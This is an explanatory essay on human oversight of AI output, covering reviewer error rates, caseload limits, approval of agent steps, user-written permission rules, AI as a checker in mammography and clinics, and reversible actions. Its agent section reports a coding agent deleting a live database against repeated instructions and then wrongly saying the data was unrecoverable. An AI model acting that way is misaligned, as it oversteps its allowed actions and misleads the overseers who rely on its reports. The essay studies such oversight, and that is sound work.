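An explanation helps a reviewer if it makes the answer quicker to check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people benefited from the AI's suggestions when they narrowed a long text to one specific claim, or when an answer was nearly right and easy to correct. On tedious tasks, people accepted wrong suggestions instead of doing the work themselves. Explanations that don't make checking easier may not help much, as in the imaging study described earlier.

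A quotation from the original file is better, as in the court experiment, but the reviewer can check only what the AI quoted. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors. In 80 of them, the quoted passage doesn't support the answer, and in the other 20 it does, but a later page overrides it. A reviewer who reads only the quotations might catch 90% of the 80 and none of the 20, or 72% of all the errors, which is very good for half a minute's work. To catch the errors where a later page overrides the quotation, she needs a source that the AI didn't select, such as the full file or a phone call to the client. The physicist and doctor who checked the radiotherapy settings against the wrong patient's chart also needed a source that hadn't been selected for them.

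Limiting caseloads gives reviewers more time per case, but someone still has to deal with the cases they no longer read. The reviewer in the earlier model needs a minute to open a file, and finds 80% of errors in five minutes but only about 45% in two and a half. If her employer halves her caseload at random to give her five minutes per file, and lets the other half through unread, she finds 80% of the errors in the files she reads but only 40% of all errors, slightly fewer than before. The limit increases the share of all errors caught if the employer hires a second reviewer for the other half, or sends her the half with most of the errors.

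Employers could cheaply test whether caseload affects reviewers' error rates by randomly assigning reviewers to 40 or 80 cases a day and auditing a sample of each group's results.

### Reviewing an agent's work

An AI agent gives a user a long series of actions to review instead of a single answer. The most obvious safeguard is to have the user approve every step, which she can do well only if she judges each one as an expert, keeps track of the agent's plan and remembers what it has already done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current interfaces don't help users with these demands on their memory. If an agent takes 60 steps, 3 of them irreversible, a user with 12 minutes can spend 12 seconds on each step or 4 minutes on each irreversible one.

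*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic, which develops agents, suggesting that as users gain experience, they let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. This may be a sensible change from approving every step to monitoring, but the measurements don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

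Users can also set rules in advance. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised the same simulated day in one of three ways: approving each action themselves, having a model handle some actions and ask about the rest, or writing four standing rules that determined which actions ran, which the software blocked and which needed approval. Standing rules save time during the task, but they protect only against actions the user anticipated.

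Reviewing the plan lets a user correct a misunderstanding before it does any damage. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent checks a plan for ambiguities before carrying it out, and asks the user about any important choice that remains open. The agent must also review its results before reporting them if it has run a plan, used tools 10 times or worked for 5 minutes. This takes very little of the user's time, but it depends on the agent noticing its own ambiguities and mistakes.

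Approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions that restricted changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Requiring approval for irreversible actions could have prevented the deletion. However, software has to recognise such actions reliably, and an agent can do a lot of harm through steps that each look harmless.

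Reviewing only an agent's final result takes the least time, but it can't prevent harm the agent has already done, and it can miss faults in how the agent worked. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants judged whether an agent had completed its tasks, using either a chat record or a diagram of its workflow. Some looked only at the output, such as the rows the agent had added to a spreadsheet, while others inspected its steps or compared sources. One fault was hard to see in the output, but the diagram showed that a link between two steps was missing.

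More information about an agent's steps doesn't necessarily improve review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer, and designed an interface to help people find errors in its answers. People who used the interface were more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. The added confidence could do harm if it leads users to stop checking sooner.

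Yan and colleagues suggest using an agent's recent errors to decide when to check its work. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a file in the wrong place after a search had shown where it was. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had already read the code containing that step. In two collections of agent records, forecasts of errors improved when they included earlier errors. Recent errors can therefore warn a supervisor without relying on the agent's own confidence. The evidence is exploratory, and the team tested its rule for handing over control only on simulated data.

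Much of this research may not reflect everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how software developers oversee agents, notes that controlled experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The case for both reviewing the plan and requiring approval for irreversible actions is currently based more on reasoning about time and harm than on measured error rates.

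### AI as the checker

Organisations can also reverse the roles, so that a person does the work and an AI checks it for mistakes. The person stays active and keeps practising her skills, and the AI doesn't get bored when errors are rare. The formula for errors after review still applies, except that *e* is now the person's error rate.

Germany's breast screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two readers checked each mammogram, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decided if they disagreed. None of them saw the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her mammogram, two or three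 senior readers looked again at the areas it had marked, so only these cases required extra work.

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, tested a similar arrangement with OpenAI in 2025. A language model read clinicians' notes during visits and alerted them to possible mistakes, and the clinicians made the final decisions. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. A 16% reduction would, for example, lower a diagnostic error rate of 10% to 8.4%.

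This study provides direct evidence from ordinary clinical work, but OpenAI helped run it and supplied the model. Patients did not report significantly better outcomes. The clinics also had to encourage staff to use the tool, which fits the earlier randomised trial, in which clinicians often ignored good advice.

The arrangement also doesn't save labour, because a person still does all the original work. It suits a clinic that wants fewer errors, but not an office that bought AI because it was short of staff.

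### When no reviewer can help

Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight is sometimes impossible. A bank may have only a second or two to approve a card payment, which is too little time for an employee to review it. In other cases the reviewer has time but can't judge the output. In an office where nobody reads Korean, a reviewer can check little more than the layout of an AI's Korean translations. More training on automation bias would not solve either problem.

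One alternative is to use the AI only where it has proved reliable. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), using an older model that detects abusive comments. They asked 240 online workers to choose keywords for identifying comments on which they would trust the model. The software ignored the model's output for all other comments.

With these rules, a larger share of the flagged comments were abusive than when the model worked alone. When the researchers had trained the model on comments from the same community, the combination of rules and model also beat ordinary keyword rules without AI. When they had trained it on other data, the combination beat the model alone but not the keyword rules, so the community would have done better without the AI. Narrower use also means that abusive comments outside the rules stay up unless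 someone else finds them.

Automatic limits work without anyone's attention. Pharmacy software can refuse any dose above a set maximum, but this won't stop a normal dose of the wrong drug. It will also block a higher dose for the rare patient who needs one, unless a doctor can authorise an exception. For AI agents, Yan and colleagues call permissions and separate environments the first line of defence, with human supervision for the decisions that remain. An agent that has access only to a test copy of a database can't delete the live one.

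The other option is to make actions reversible. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to customers' records, 10 of them wrong, and a hurried reviewer would catch 3 of the errors before they took effect. If the company instead keeps the old records for a month, and customers or staff report 8 of the errors in that time, only 2 become permanent instead of 7. The 8 errors still cause trouble until someone reports them, so this works for an address or a delivery date but not for a drug that a patient has already taken.
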